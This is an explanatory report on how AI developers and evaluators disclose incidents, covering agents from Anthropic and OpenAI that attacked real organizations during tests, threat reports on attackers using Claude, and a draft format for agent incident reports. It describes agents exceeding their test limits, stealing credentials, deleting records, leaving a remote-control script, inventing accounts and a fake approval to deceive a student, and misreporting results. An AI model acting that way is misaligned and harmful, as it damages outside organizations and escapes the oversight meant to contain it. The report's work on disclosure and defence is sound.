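METR is to investigate all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The investigation is much broader than METR's review at OpenAI. METR had not yet reported its findings when Anthropic published its September assessment, so most of what is known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

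### Notices to people who had noticed nothing

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on Monday, July 27, three days after it identified the incidents and three days before it told the public. It reached two of the organizations, and neither had detected the activity. It was still trying to reach the third when it published.

It is unclear whether Anthropic ever reached the third organization. In September it wrote that it had notified all affected parties, but in July it had used "notified" for all three organizations, including the one it could not reach. A developer that reports an incident should give both the date it sent each notice and the date someone read it, because stolen credentials keep working until the affected organization cancels them.

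The details in a notice also matter. In July, Anthropic's public account of the Opus 4.7 incident mentioned stolen credentials and data. Its September assessment adds that the agent deleted records. A company that knows only about the theft will change its passwords, but may not check for missing records until its backups have expired. Anthropic may well have told the company about the deletions privately in July. The assessment also says that the research model left a remote-control script on the system it entered, which someone had to find and remove.

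Ordinary threat sharing fits the PyPI incident quite well, because the owners of affected systems could search for the malicious package by name without knowing that an AI agent wrote it. Anthropic gave the registry's staff the relevant indicators. It now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages on isolated machines to check them for malware. That makes the number less alarming, although the company whose credentials leaked was one of them. Anthropic does not say whether it contacted the owners of the other 14 systems individually.

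Machines on the internet get scanned all the time, so notifying the owners of the 9,000 scanned targets would mostly waste people's time. A developer could reasonably limit its notices to organizations where an agent logged in, ran code, or copied or changed something.

Anthropic also had to correct itself. In July it wrote that its agents had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the agents' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It corrected two facts in the September assessment a day after publishing it. It is reasonable to risk mistakes like these in order to report quickly. But an affected organization can start its cleanup with a list of times, accounts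 and files, so the first notice does not have to explain the agent's motives.

### The British test that reached a student in Texas

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In late July, it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The 44 runs with other models had none.

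AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access at all, but not by what followed.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and warned the project's maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts created by the agent insisted that he was wrong. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. Demir told Reuters in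 an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026) that he thought he had been arguing with a human.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped every run within an hour. Later that day, AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national CERT, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI also informed CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing, according to a reader's summary of AISI's technical report in the comments on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

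AISI told GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. SC Media lists the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI among the others AISI contacted.

It is harder to say when each of them heard. Insurance Business' *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* reports that Demir learned the truth "only weeks later". AISI's August 4 post suggests that the notices had gone out by then, at most ten days after he spotted the code. GitHub's notice may have reached him first and AISI's call later, but AISI's post gives no dates for individual notices.

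Demir had a practical reason to want to be told early. According to a diagram from the technical report, which Willison reproduces, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious user, presumably Demir, tested the code. Isolating the code was a sensible precaution and apparently contained the damage, but he would still have wanted to know that the agent had been inside.

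GitHub had its own evidence, because it had suspended one of the agents' accounts for hosting malicious code and an agent had then appealed. To GitHub, the account presumably looked like any other abusive user's. A platform that suspends many accounts can't report each one to a CERT in case a government laboratory is responsible. Only AISI could identify the agents' accounts, using its logs.

### Who sends the notice

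| | Anthropic's July disclosure | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the models | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Evaluator running the test environment | Irregular | AISI |
| Who found the problem | Anthropic, in old records | AISI, through a security alert |
| Who told those affected | Anthropic | AISI, partly through GitHub |
| First known action to discovery | About three months | Three days |
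| Discovery to public account | Six days | Seven days |

In both cases, the organization that found the problem sent the notices, which makes sense because it had the records and could answer questions. It was also fairly lucky that one organization clearly took charge each time. If Irregular had found the April incident first, it might have left the notice to Anthropic because the model was Anthropic's, while Anthropic assumed Irregular had handled it. Or both might have contacted those affected and given different accounts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts contracts and evidence among the issues these incidents raise.

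The evaluator usually knows more about the environment and the addresses an agent could reach. The developer is likely to have more security staff and be better known. A contract could make whichever of them has the most complete logs responsible for telling those affected, with the other taking over if no notice has gone out within a day or two. The developer would also need to tell the evaluator at once when it finds something, since the evaluator may be running the same faulty environment for other clients. Anthropic stopped its own tests on July 23 and says it notified Irregular on July 27, although the two also worked together on the review.

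Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to isolating the test, checking beforehand that the isolation works, telling the agent what is off limits, and monitoring it live. If the agent breaks the limits, the monitor should end the run and alert a human. Anthropic does not say what that human should do if the agent has already reached somebody else's system.

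A platform such as GitHub or PyPI can remove what an agent left behind and contact users whom the developer knows only by a screen name. The platform did not run the test, so it should not have to answer for it.

Anthropic may not have warned other evaluators about Mythos 5 when a warning could have been useful. By July 24 Anthropic knew that the model had attacked real systems in a test with an open internet connection. AISI's agents, most of them running the same model with the same kind of access, began their unsanctioned actions on July 25. Anthropic does not mention warning other evaluators before its public post on July 30, when it encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

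A short message that Friday could have led AISI to cut the connection before the weekend. It might also have changed nothing, because OpenAI's announcement had been public since July 21 and AISI still left internet access on. AISI now says it did not revisit the risk quickly enough. But a warning about the model an evaluator is testing is harder to ignore than news of another company's accident. To send one, a developer needs little more than an up-to-date list of who is testing which model, and a developer that supplies unreleased models must already have most of it.

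### Reaching a stranger's security team

Anthropic does not explain how it tried to contact the organization it could not reach. A developer in that position can use several channels, though most were designed for slightly different problems.

The neatest way to find a contact is through security.txt, a short text file that an organization puts at a standard address on its website. It names a contact for security reports and gives an expiry date for the information. Researchers use it mainly to report software flaws, so the contact may be a bug bounty company that rejects reports that don't include a reproducible flaw. An intruder may also have altered the file. The bigger difficulty is that the organizations that publish the file are the careful ones. Anthropic's agents got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, and a company with those faults is unlikely to have a security.txt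 file or anyone on call to read the messages.

Many organizations also have an abuse mailbox, usually "abuse@" followed by their domain name. The registries that allocate internet addresses list an abuse contact for each block of addresses, which helps when the developer has only an IP address from its agent's log. People normally write to these mailboxes to report spam or attacks coming from the recipient's network. A developer's message disclosing an attack on that network is likely to join a queue of thousands of automated complaints, and software may answer it.

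If the affected company rents its servers, the address in the log identifies the hosting provider. The provider knows who the customer is, as Modal did in the OpenAI incident, and can isolate a machine in an emergency. But it may forward the developer's notice to an employee who left years ago, or mistake it for a complaint about the customer and suspend the company that was attacked. Privacy rules may also stop the provider from telling the developer who the customer is, in which case the developer never learns whether the right person read the notice.

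A national CERT can help with several of these difficulties. It has contacts at many organizations, it can call a foreign counterpart if the server is abroad, and a recipient is more likely to believe it than an unknown engineer at an AI company. However, it may have no contact at a small private firm, and it will probably deal with hospitals and power companies first. The developer also has to know which country's CERT to call, which can be hard to tell when a company has its office in one country and its server in another.

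Registering in advance avoids much of this. AISI recommends the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which sends UK organizations alerts about the domains and network addresses they register. If an AI developer gave the NCSC the addresses its agent had reached, the service could find the registered owners even if the developer didn't know who they were. The service can't match unregistered addresses, so the smallest companies would still depend on slower routes.

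None of these is a reason to wait. A developer can try all of them on the same day, keep the first message short, and hold back the stolen data and the list of weaknesses until it knows who has answered.

### How a recipient can tell a real notice from a fraud

A real warning from an AI developer can look like phishing. Suppose the manager of a small company receives an email from someone at a famous AI laboratory, saying that its agent has accidentally broken into the company's database, that the passwords need changing today, and that the details are in the attachment. A manager with any decent security training will have been taught to delete an email like that.

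If such a notice includes facts that an outsider couldn't know, like the names of the files the agent opened, the recipient can tell that the matter is serious but can't confirm who sent the notice. A criminal who carried out the break-in would know the same facts, and so would anyone who had bought the data.

To verify who sent the notice, the recipient needs contact details from another source. It can look up the laboratory's security contact and quote the case number from the notice. This works only if the people who answer know about the case, including outside working hours. The laboratory could also publish a list of genuine case numbers without naming the organizations. A digital signature would be stronger proof, but many small companies would not know how to check one. For them, calling the national CERT is probably easier, provided that the laboratory has told the CERT first.

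The laboratory can also keep a genuine notice from looking like a fraud. It does not need to ask for a password or payment, and it should never ask the recipient to run a program. If the recipient needs files, the laboratory can send them after the two have spoken.

A false notice could lead a company to stop investigating a real break-in. The criminal responsible might pose as an AI laboratory, apologize for a test that went wrong, and assure the company that all copies of its data have been destroyed. A company should therefore confirm who sent a notice before relying on its reassurances, though it can change its passwords without waiting.

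AI agents make this worse because they can write such messages. In AISI's test, an agent invented people, had one of them vouch for another, and left a fake automated message saying that its code had already been approved. When AISI later contacted Demir, he had good reason to be wary of strangers offering help. A notice through GitHub, where the whole argument had taken place, was more likely to be believed than an email from an unfamiliar address.

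### How one disclosure led to other searches

OpenAI's first announcement gave few details, but it was enough to prompt Anthropic to check whether any of its own agents had reached the internet during a test, which it could do from its own records. The evidence had been there since January, but nobody had had a strong enough reason to look for it.

An earlier warning might have prevented one of the incidents. The research model's written reasoning mentions June 2026, so its break-in probably happened around then. A team at OpenAI had seen agents with disallowed internet access in late May. If OpenAI had told other laboratories then, and Anthropic had reacted as quickly as it did in July, Anthropic would have closed the connection before the break-in. A public admission was unlikely at that stage, but a confidential report would have been easier to send.

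CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* covered AISI's incident in early August alongside new reports from OpenAI and a private testing company. AISI discovered its incident through its own security alert, so the earlier disclosures did not prompt the discovery, but the institute is now auditing its past tests for similar behavior it may have missed. Anthropic found its January incident only because METR needed the records, which suggests that preparing for an outside review can be as good a reason to check past records as another company's disclosure.

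A disclosure is more useful to others when it includes the instructions the agents were given. Schneier points out that AISI, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published its exact instructions. After reading them, he concluded that the agents had found loopholes in the rules and had not broken any. Another evaluator can compare those instructions with its own and look for the same gaps.

Compared side by side, the accounts also show a pattern of agents misbehaving when they hit an obstacle or their task seemed impossible, which would be easy to miss in any one account. Many of OpenAI's agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target before it turned to the real company, and the research model went looking elsewhere after its target machine shut down on a timer. In some of AISI's runs, the wrong instructions made the task look unsolvable.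 Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so this doesn't explain every case. But evaluators can check for such problems, and Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before a test that the agent can complete the task.

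## The GTG-1002 report: what AI companies publish about attackers who use their models

The agents in the July 2026 incidents attacked real organizations although nobody had asked them to. AI developers have more experience with customers who deliberately use a model to attack someone, and several publish regular reports on such attacks. The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 and found that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organizations. The main public account is Anthropic's 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

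### From detection to publication

The attackers had built software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and handed them to many copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing their clients' defenses.

According to Anthropic, the group was detected because it sustained the attack. At the busiest times, its software sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than any human could type. Anthropic does not explain exactly what triggered the alert.

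Humans still chose the targets, approved each move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what to steal. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, but doesn't explain how it counted. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described Claude's role more modestly in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had built the software, which was the hardest part. He also thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

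Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, which SC Media put at roughly 10 to 17 percent of the targets. It notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organizations "where appropriate", a phrase that doesn't specify how many of the thirty targets it told, or when. Anthropic was much more specific about its notices in July 2026, when its own agents had carried out the intrusions.

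The notices mattered because banning a Claude account does not remove an attacker from a victim's network. In one of the report's examples, Claude creates a new user account in the victim's system so that the attackers can return. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, who might never use Claude, in which case Anthropic could not see what they did.

The public report came out about two months after detection. That is a reasonable delay for a general account of a campaign, but far too long for an organization with an intruder still inside. Those organizations had to rely on the private notices for a timely warning.

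### The complaint about missing indicators

The report describes six phases of the campaign, from choosing a target to writing up the results. For two intrusions, it gives the hours Claude worked and the minutes the human operators worked. It lists the kinds of organization attacked: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It contains no domain, server address, file hash or account name that a security team could search for.

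Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. A consultant who goes by Kostas T rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. One critic quoted by BleepingComputer suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators so that nobody could call the company out. BleepingComputer sent Anthropic technical questions and got no answer.

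Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and the points where the agents had failed.

Beaumont's two complaints are slightly in tension. If the attackers used common open-source tools, indicators for those tools would add almost nothing, since the hash of a popular network scanner also matches the copies that legitimate testers run. Indicators for the group's own servers would have been more useful. Anthropic evidently had some, because Klein told CyberScoop that overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups had helped Anthropic attribute the campaign.

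Klein replied to the critics that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. He did not explain why other defenders could not have the indicators, and the sharing did not help a chemical manufacturer with no such agreement.

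Anthropic's later practice is closer to what the critics wanted. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for several cases, including the attackers' server addresses, domains, Telegram groups and the places where they stored stolen data. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, which partly meets Easterly's request.

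In one of the newer cases, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic says it banned the accounts and added monitoring. It also says in general terms that it shares intelligence with industry partners, but it doesn't mention telling the makers of these products, who needed the details most. A developer that finds a working exploit in an attacker's session should report it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure as well as write a threat report.

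### What a developer can see

The model behind Claude Code runs on a remote server, while the program runs on the customer's machine. To scan a network, the model returns a command, the customer's machine runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text, an exchange developers call a tool call. Anthropic can therefore read the command and the output, but it cannot see the traffic between the attacker's machine and the target.

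Tool calls can still yield very good indicators. A command that creates a hidden user account contains the account's name, and one that sends out stolen files contains their destination. The developer also knows when the model issued each command, so the affected organization can check its own logs for those minutes. A private notice can accomplish more here than any published list, because much of this information, such as the name of the hidden account, is useful only to that organization.

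File hashes are less dependable. The developer may have the source code of malware that its model wrote, but the attacker compiles it on another machine, and any change produces a different hash.

A developer also holds account records, such as email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and the network addresses people log in from. These are mostly useful to the police and other AI companies, because the target of an attack never sees, for example, the credit card used to pay for the model.

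Account records can mislead, too. The September 2026 report describes Iranian users who registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location but repeatedly named their employers and roles to Claude, so their prompts were better evidence of who they were than their registrations. In other cases the account belonged to a victim. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, and mixed the attack traffic with the rightful owners' traffic. A developer that assumed the account holder was the attacker would have accused the wrong party, and an investigator could easily have made the same mistake about Modal's customer in the OpenAI incident.

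A developer also cannot always believe what it reads in its own logs. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

OpenAI faced a human version of this problem in October 2026. It had banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation in Latin America. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators had used ChatGPT to update their bosses. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create any campaign material with its models, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI had a detailed record of what the operators claimed to have achieved, but they had reasons to exaggerate to their bosses.

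When attackers use several models, each developer sees only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that a single operation may use different models at different stages. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cite an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the intruders used both OpenAI's models and Claude. Neither company could have reconstructed that attack from its own records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to spread their work across more models and platforms, until no single observer has enough data to detect an attack reliably. They propose a common alert standard, an exchange where model providers and cloud companies could combine their evidence, and decoy systems that would record how hostile agents behave.

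### The reports of 2026

OpenAI's recent reports deal largely with scams and influence operations, in which people spread propaganda under false identities. For a newspaper editor who receives an article from an unknown journalist, the journalist's name is a more useful indicator than a file hash, because the editor can look up the name. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, describes a Russian-run research center and an Iranian operation that placed almost a hundred articles under fake bylines. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the center's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, so they had as much reason to want a warning as the editors did.

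| | Anthropic on GTG-1002, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One spying campaign | Seven kinds of misuse, from hacking to fraud | Two influence operations |
| Indicators | None | Server addresses, domains, Telegram groups and malware names, in some cases | The front organization and the fake persona behind it |
| Methods | Described by phase, in general terms | Described case by case, with snippets of code and prompts | False identities, fake leaked documents, planted articles |
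| Who was affected | Technology, finance, chemicals, government | Varies by case; includes ministries, drone makers, hotel Wi-Fi companies and an airline | Audiences in Latin America, especially Argentina and Bolivia, and news outlets |
| Notices | Authorities, partners, and affected organizations "where appropriate" | Authorities and partners; victims in the case of the ShinyHunters criminals | "Relevant authorities", according to Bot Mutiny |

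The reporting is weakest on notices to victims. In the case of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic writes that it worked with the victims to deal with the threat. Elsewhere it mostly repeats the phrase "where appropriate" from 2025. Readers can't tell whether a particular hotel company or ministry was told about its break-in.

Google is in a different position, because it also owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. The May 2026 edition of its regular report on AI threats, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), draws on both Mandiant's investigations and activity seen in Gemini, Google's own model. An investigator at Google may be able to compare what an attacker asked a model to do with what happened on the victim's machines, but only when the attacker used Gemini and the victim hired Mandiant, which can't be very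 common. The November edition, which has the same title, also covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools.

A Google case from September illustrates what the second viewpoint adds. According to SecurityBrief, the intruder entered a victim's cloud account through an exposed access token, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware to run unauthorized AI work. The cloud account's own records show those steps, which the model's developer would not normally see. Google responded to several such campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to adjust its safety systems.

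In July 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report on CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data from hotel guests and delivering malware to them. Two months later Anthropic described a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that had used the same method. The group had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' connections to its own servers. Anthropic could add that AI-driven workflows were behind much of the group's operation, but a defender had to read both companies' reports to connect this with Microsoft's account of the technique.

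### Reasons for holding back

Customers' privacy is the reason that deserves the most weight, although Klein gave a different one. A developer's logs contain whatever people have typed, and an honest security tester types much the same things as an attacker, which is why GTG-1002's cover story worked. If a developer circulated the name and prompts of every customer who seemed to be attacking something, some of those customers would be testers working with a client's permission. They could lose their accounts at several AI companies at once, and strangers would learn their clients' security weaknesses.

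Sharing logs carelessly is even riskier when the attacker used a stolen key, because the log may mix the attacker's requests with those of the company that owns the key. Even a log that contains only the attacker's work may include a lot of other people's data. The hacktivist with the stolen keys took about 140,000 records from one political platform, including people's political opinions. Sharing such a transcript unedited would spread the data further.

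Privacy is a reason to withhold prompts, names and payment details, or to release them only to investigators with a legal right to them, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the address of a server that received stolen files. The developer can share the address without the private details, much as a company removes its employees' names before sharing an indicator. It should first check that the server isn't an innocent customer's hijacked machine.

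A list of server addresses would have been a small disclosure compared with the personal details Anthropic has published about people it was confident were attackers. Its September 2026 report describes two members of GTG-10007 as computer science undergraduates in Hunan and names the company where one of them had interned.

Disclosing details during an investigation can warn the attacker, but that risk shrinks quickly. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it investigated, so the group knew in September 2025 that it had been caught. It may not have known which of its servers and hidden accounts Anthropic had identified. Withholding those details for a few weeks could have given the affected organizations time to clean up, but by November this reason for withholding them was much weaker.

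GTG-20006 had agents that watched for security products detecting its malware and then rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Publishing a file hash might therefore stop such a group only briefly. But the hash would still help an organization search its old records for an earlier infection, and Anthropic published the names of the group's malware anyway. Such fast adaptation is a reason to send indicators to defenders sooner, through software that can act on them immediately.

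Uncertain attribution should be the easiest objection to sharing indicators to answer, because a company can block a hostile server without knowing which country pays for it. Yet Anthropic withheld the indicators, which don't depend on attribution, and publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which is the claim most likely to be wrong and hardest for outsiders to check. Klein described some of the evidence to CyberScoop but said he could not reveal everything. The targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and the operators worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to pause for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose a closely monitored American model, and wondered if they had wanted someone to notice.

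Attribution matters more when a report accuses an organization by name. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced that the company had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community and is based in Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute angrily disputed press coverage of the findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. A developer needs strong evidence before it publicly accuses an organization, but much less to warn a newspaper privately that a contributor may not exist.

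That leaves commercial interest, which encourages publication as much as it encourages silence. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* defends the reports but calls them marketing, meant to show customers that the company detected an attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which briefly summarizes the November findings, also promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini. Anthropic argued in its GTG-1002 report that the abilities attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defense.

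This doesn't make the findings false, but it does mean that a company can get most of the publicity from a dramatic story, while indicators mainly let outsiders check it. Companies that sell threat intelligence also have a reason to keep the fullest version for paying customers. So a company that is eager to publicize a report but leaves out the indicators should explain the omission better than Anthropic did in 2025.

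### Readers without a sharing agreement

The best argument for public reports is that anyone can read them. Forrester's analysts point out that only AI providers can see how attackers use their models, and compare the providers' reports to the alerts that ISACs send their members. They also complain that security companies often require a non-disclosure agreement before sharing any details. A small chemical manufacturer that belongs to no ISAC and has no agreement with Anthropic could still learn from the GTG-1002 report that a spying group had used AI agents to target its industry.

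The description of the group's methods also held up well. By September 2026 Anthropic was seeing the same methods among criminals, lone activists and other spies, partly because anyone can now download ready-made software for running attack agents. Beaumont still has a point. Anthropic concedes that the attacks in its later report relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. The small manufacturer would have got from the 2025 report only advice it had heard many times before, and nothing to look for in its logs.

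Anthropic had options between sharing only with Klein's private circle and publishing to the whole internet. In its September 2026 report, it published a sample of a network of about seventy fake news sites and made the full list of domains and accounts available separately. For GTG-1002, it could have sent each breached organization the details of its own intrusion straight away, given national CERTs and the relevant ISACs the server addresses under a TLP:AMBER or TLP:GREEN label, and published the addresses once the cleanup was over. A CERT could then have warned organizations that had no agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic may have done part of this, since it does not identify the authorities it told.

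The existing channels would have needed no changes for that, since GTG-1002 was the kind of hostile outsider they were designed for.

Organizations outside the private circle can also give AI developers evidence. Anthropic found a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic, one of the influence operations described in its September 2026 report, after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group. The project independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, which would have been hard for Anthropic to do from a chat log.

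## Describing an agent incident in a shared format

Threat reports work well for describing attackers like GTG-1002, whose human operators chose the targets and decided what to steal. A laboratory reporting on its own agent may have to describe thousands of actions that nobody ordered, using records that contain many other people's passwords. The report must also be in a format that the recipient's software can read.

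Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, so they drafted a list of what such a report should record (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

### Seventeen things to record

Two editorial authors, Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse, drew up the list with input from 23 experts at universities and companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. They started by comparing official definitions of an AI system and an AI agent. An ordinary AI system performs a task, often in a single exchange, while an agent pursues a goal through many steps. An agent can also do more to the computers around it, and it may consist of several models working together. The list has a group of things to record for each of these differences.

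| Group | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| The agent and the path it took | Messages between agent and user; the agent's written reasoning; the origin of outside data; everything it read and changed; the autonomy its design allowed; the autonomy it exercised |
| What the agent could do | Trust boundaries; available tools; tools it used, with inputs and responses; actions on the operating system; the identity it acted under; the chain of delegation back to whoever started it; login tokens |
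| The agent's parts | The planned arrangement of agents; the arrangement that ran; the protocols that coordinated them; the messages they exchanged |

Several entries come in pairs, one for the design and one for what happened, because the two can differ. Phone apps, for example, often request more permissions than they use. OpenAI designed its test to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but the agents contacted one another and some got out of the test environment. Filling in both entries would have recorded this difference, which is most of what another laboratory needs to know.

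The delegation chain matters most in a hijacking. An agent may be working with an employee's permissions, or for another agent under an account of its own. If it does something harmful, the source may be whoever gave the order, a document the agent read, or a tool someone had tampered with. An investigator needs a record of each step to tell these apart.

The paper leaves open how far back the record should go. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues think may be too short if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory and waits. By the time Anthropic found its January break-in, a company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the ones from January.

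The authors call the list preliminary and don't test it on a real incident in the paper. They wrote it mainly for compromised agents, meaning agents that an attacker has hijacked or tampered with. They suggest that it could also describe incidents the agent itself causes, and mention the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. But the list still reflects its focus on compromised agents, because it has no entry for the outside organization the agent broke into or for whether anyone has stopped the agent.

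### How the list compares with MITRE's scheme and CISA's checklists

MITRE, a US nonprofit that maintains widely used catalogs of attack techniques, has a scheme for sharing AI incidents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it covers AI systems but not the features specific to agents. If a chatbot reveals a secret, the question and answer may be enough to explain what went wrong. They would explain much less if an agent read a poisoned document on Monday, stored an instruction from it, and acted on it on Thursday.

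CISA's checklists concentrate on the attacker and the target, while the 17 elements describe the agent itself, including what it read, what it was allowed to do and on whose behalf it acted. CISA also asks for the model's name, version and developer. The 17 elements have no separate entry for these, perhaps because the list focuses on what agents add to ordinary AI systems, so a laboratory would do well to fill in both forms.

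A completed form would be dangerous, though, because it could contain login tokens, private messages and a good description of how to repeat the attack. Pustozerova and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into a system only because the law will then force its owner to publish a revealing report. They propose separating what a company logs from what it discloses, with different versions for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce the incident, and for a court.

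They would also replace free text with standard categories, each broad enough to cover many incidents, so that readers can't work out who sent a report. That works for common incidents, but it would have done little to hide OpenAI's identity in July 2026, when a report about "an AI developer's test agent" and "a platform that hosts AI models" would have identified both companies.

### The Hugging Face case in STIX

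A STIX version of the Hugging Face case can be small. The one below uses only public facts. The security company Elastic has matched the stages of the intrusion to techniques in MITRE's catalog, so the attack patterns can include standard reference numbers.

| STIX object | Content | Links to other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | OpenAI, with a security contact | Related to the tool |
| Identity | Hugging Face | |
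| Tool | OpenAI's test agents | Targets Hugging Face; targets the vulnerability |
| Vulnerability | The Artifactory flaw the agents used to leave their test | |
| Attack pattern | Exploiting a public-facing application (T1190) | Targets Hugging Face; related to the tool |
| Attack pattern | Finding unprotected credentials (T1552) | Targets Hugging Face; related to the tool |
| Incident | A name and a short description | Related to all of the above |
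| Report | A title, a date and a list of the other objects | |

STIX stores each object, and each link between objects, as a list of named values. The agents and their link to Hugging Face look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "tool",
    "spec_version": "2.1",
    "id": "tool--5a0c1f3e-8b72-4d16-9e4a-c3d7b2f61a08",
    "created": "2026-08-27T09:00:00.000Z",
    "modified": "2026-08-27T09:00:00.000Z",
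    "name": "OpenAI test agents",
    "description": "Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model during the ExploitGym test",
    "object_marking_refs": [
      "marking-definition--613f2e26-407d-48c7-9eca-b8e91df99dc9"
    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "spec_version": "2.1",
    "id": "relationship--c94e7a60-3d18-4f2b-8a57-0be6d15f92c3",
    "created": "2026-08-27T09:00:00.000Z",
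    "modified": "2026-08-27T09:00:00.000Z",
    "relationship_type": "targets",
    "source_ref": "tool--5a0c1f3e-8b72-4d16-9e4a-c3d7b2f61a08",
    "target_ref": "identity--e27b94d1-0f5c-4a83-b6d9-71c8e05a3f42",
    "start_time": "2026-07-09T02:28:00.000Z",
    "stop_time": "2026-07-13T14:14:00.000Z",
    "object_marking_refs": [
      "marking-definition--613f2e26-407d-48c7-9eca-b8e91df99dc9"
    ]
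  }
]
```

The creation dates and most of the identifiers are invented for the example. The long number after "marking-definition" is the real, fixed code for TLP:WHITE, the older name for TLP:CLEAR, which is the right label for facts that are already public. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) still has only the four older labels built in, so a sender who wants TLP:AMBER+STRICT has to define it through an extension.

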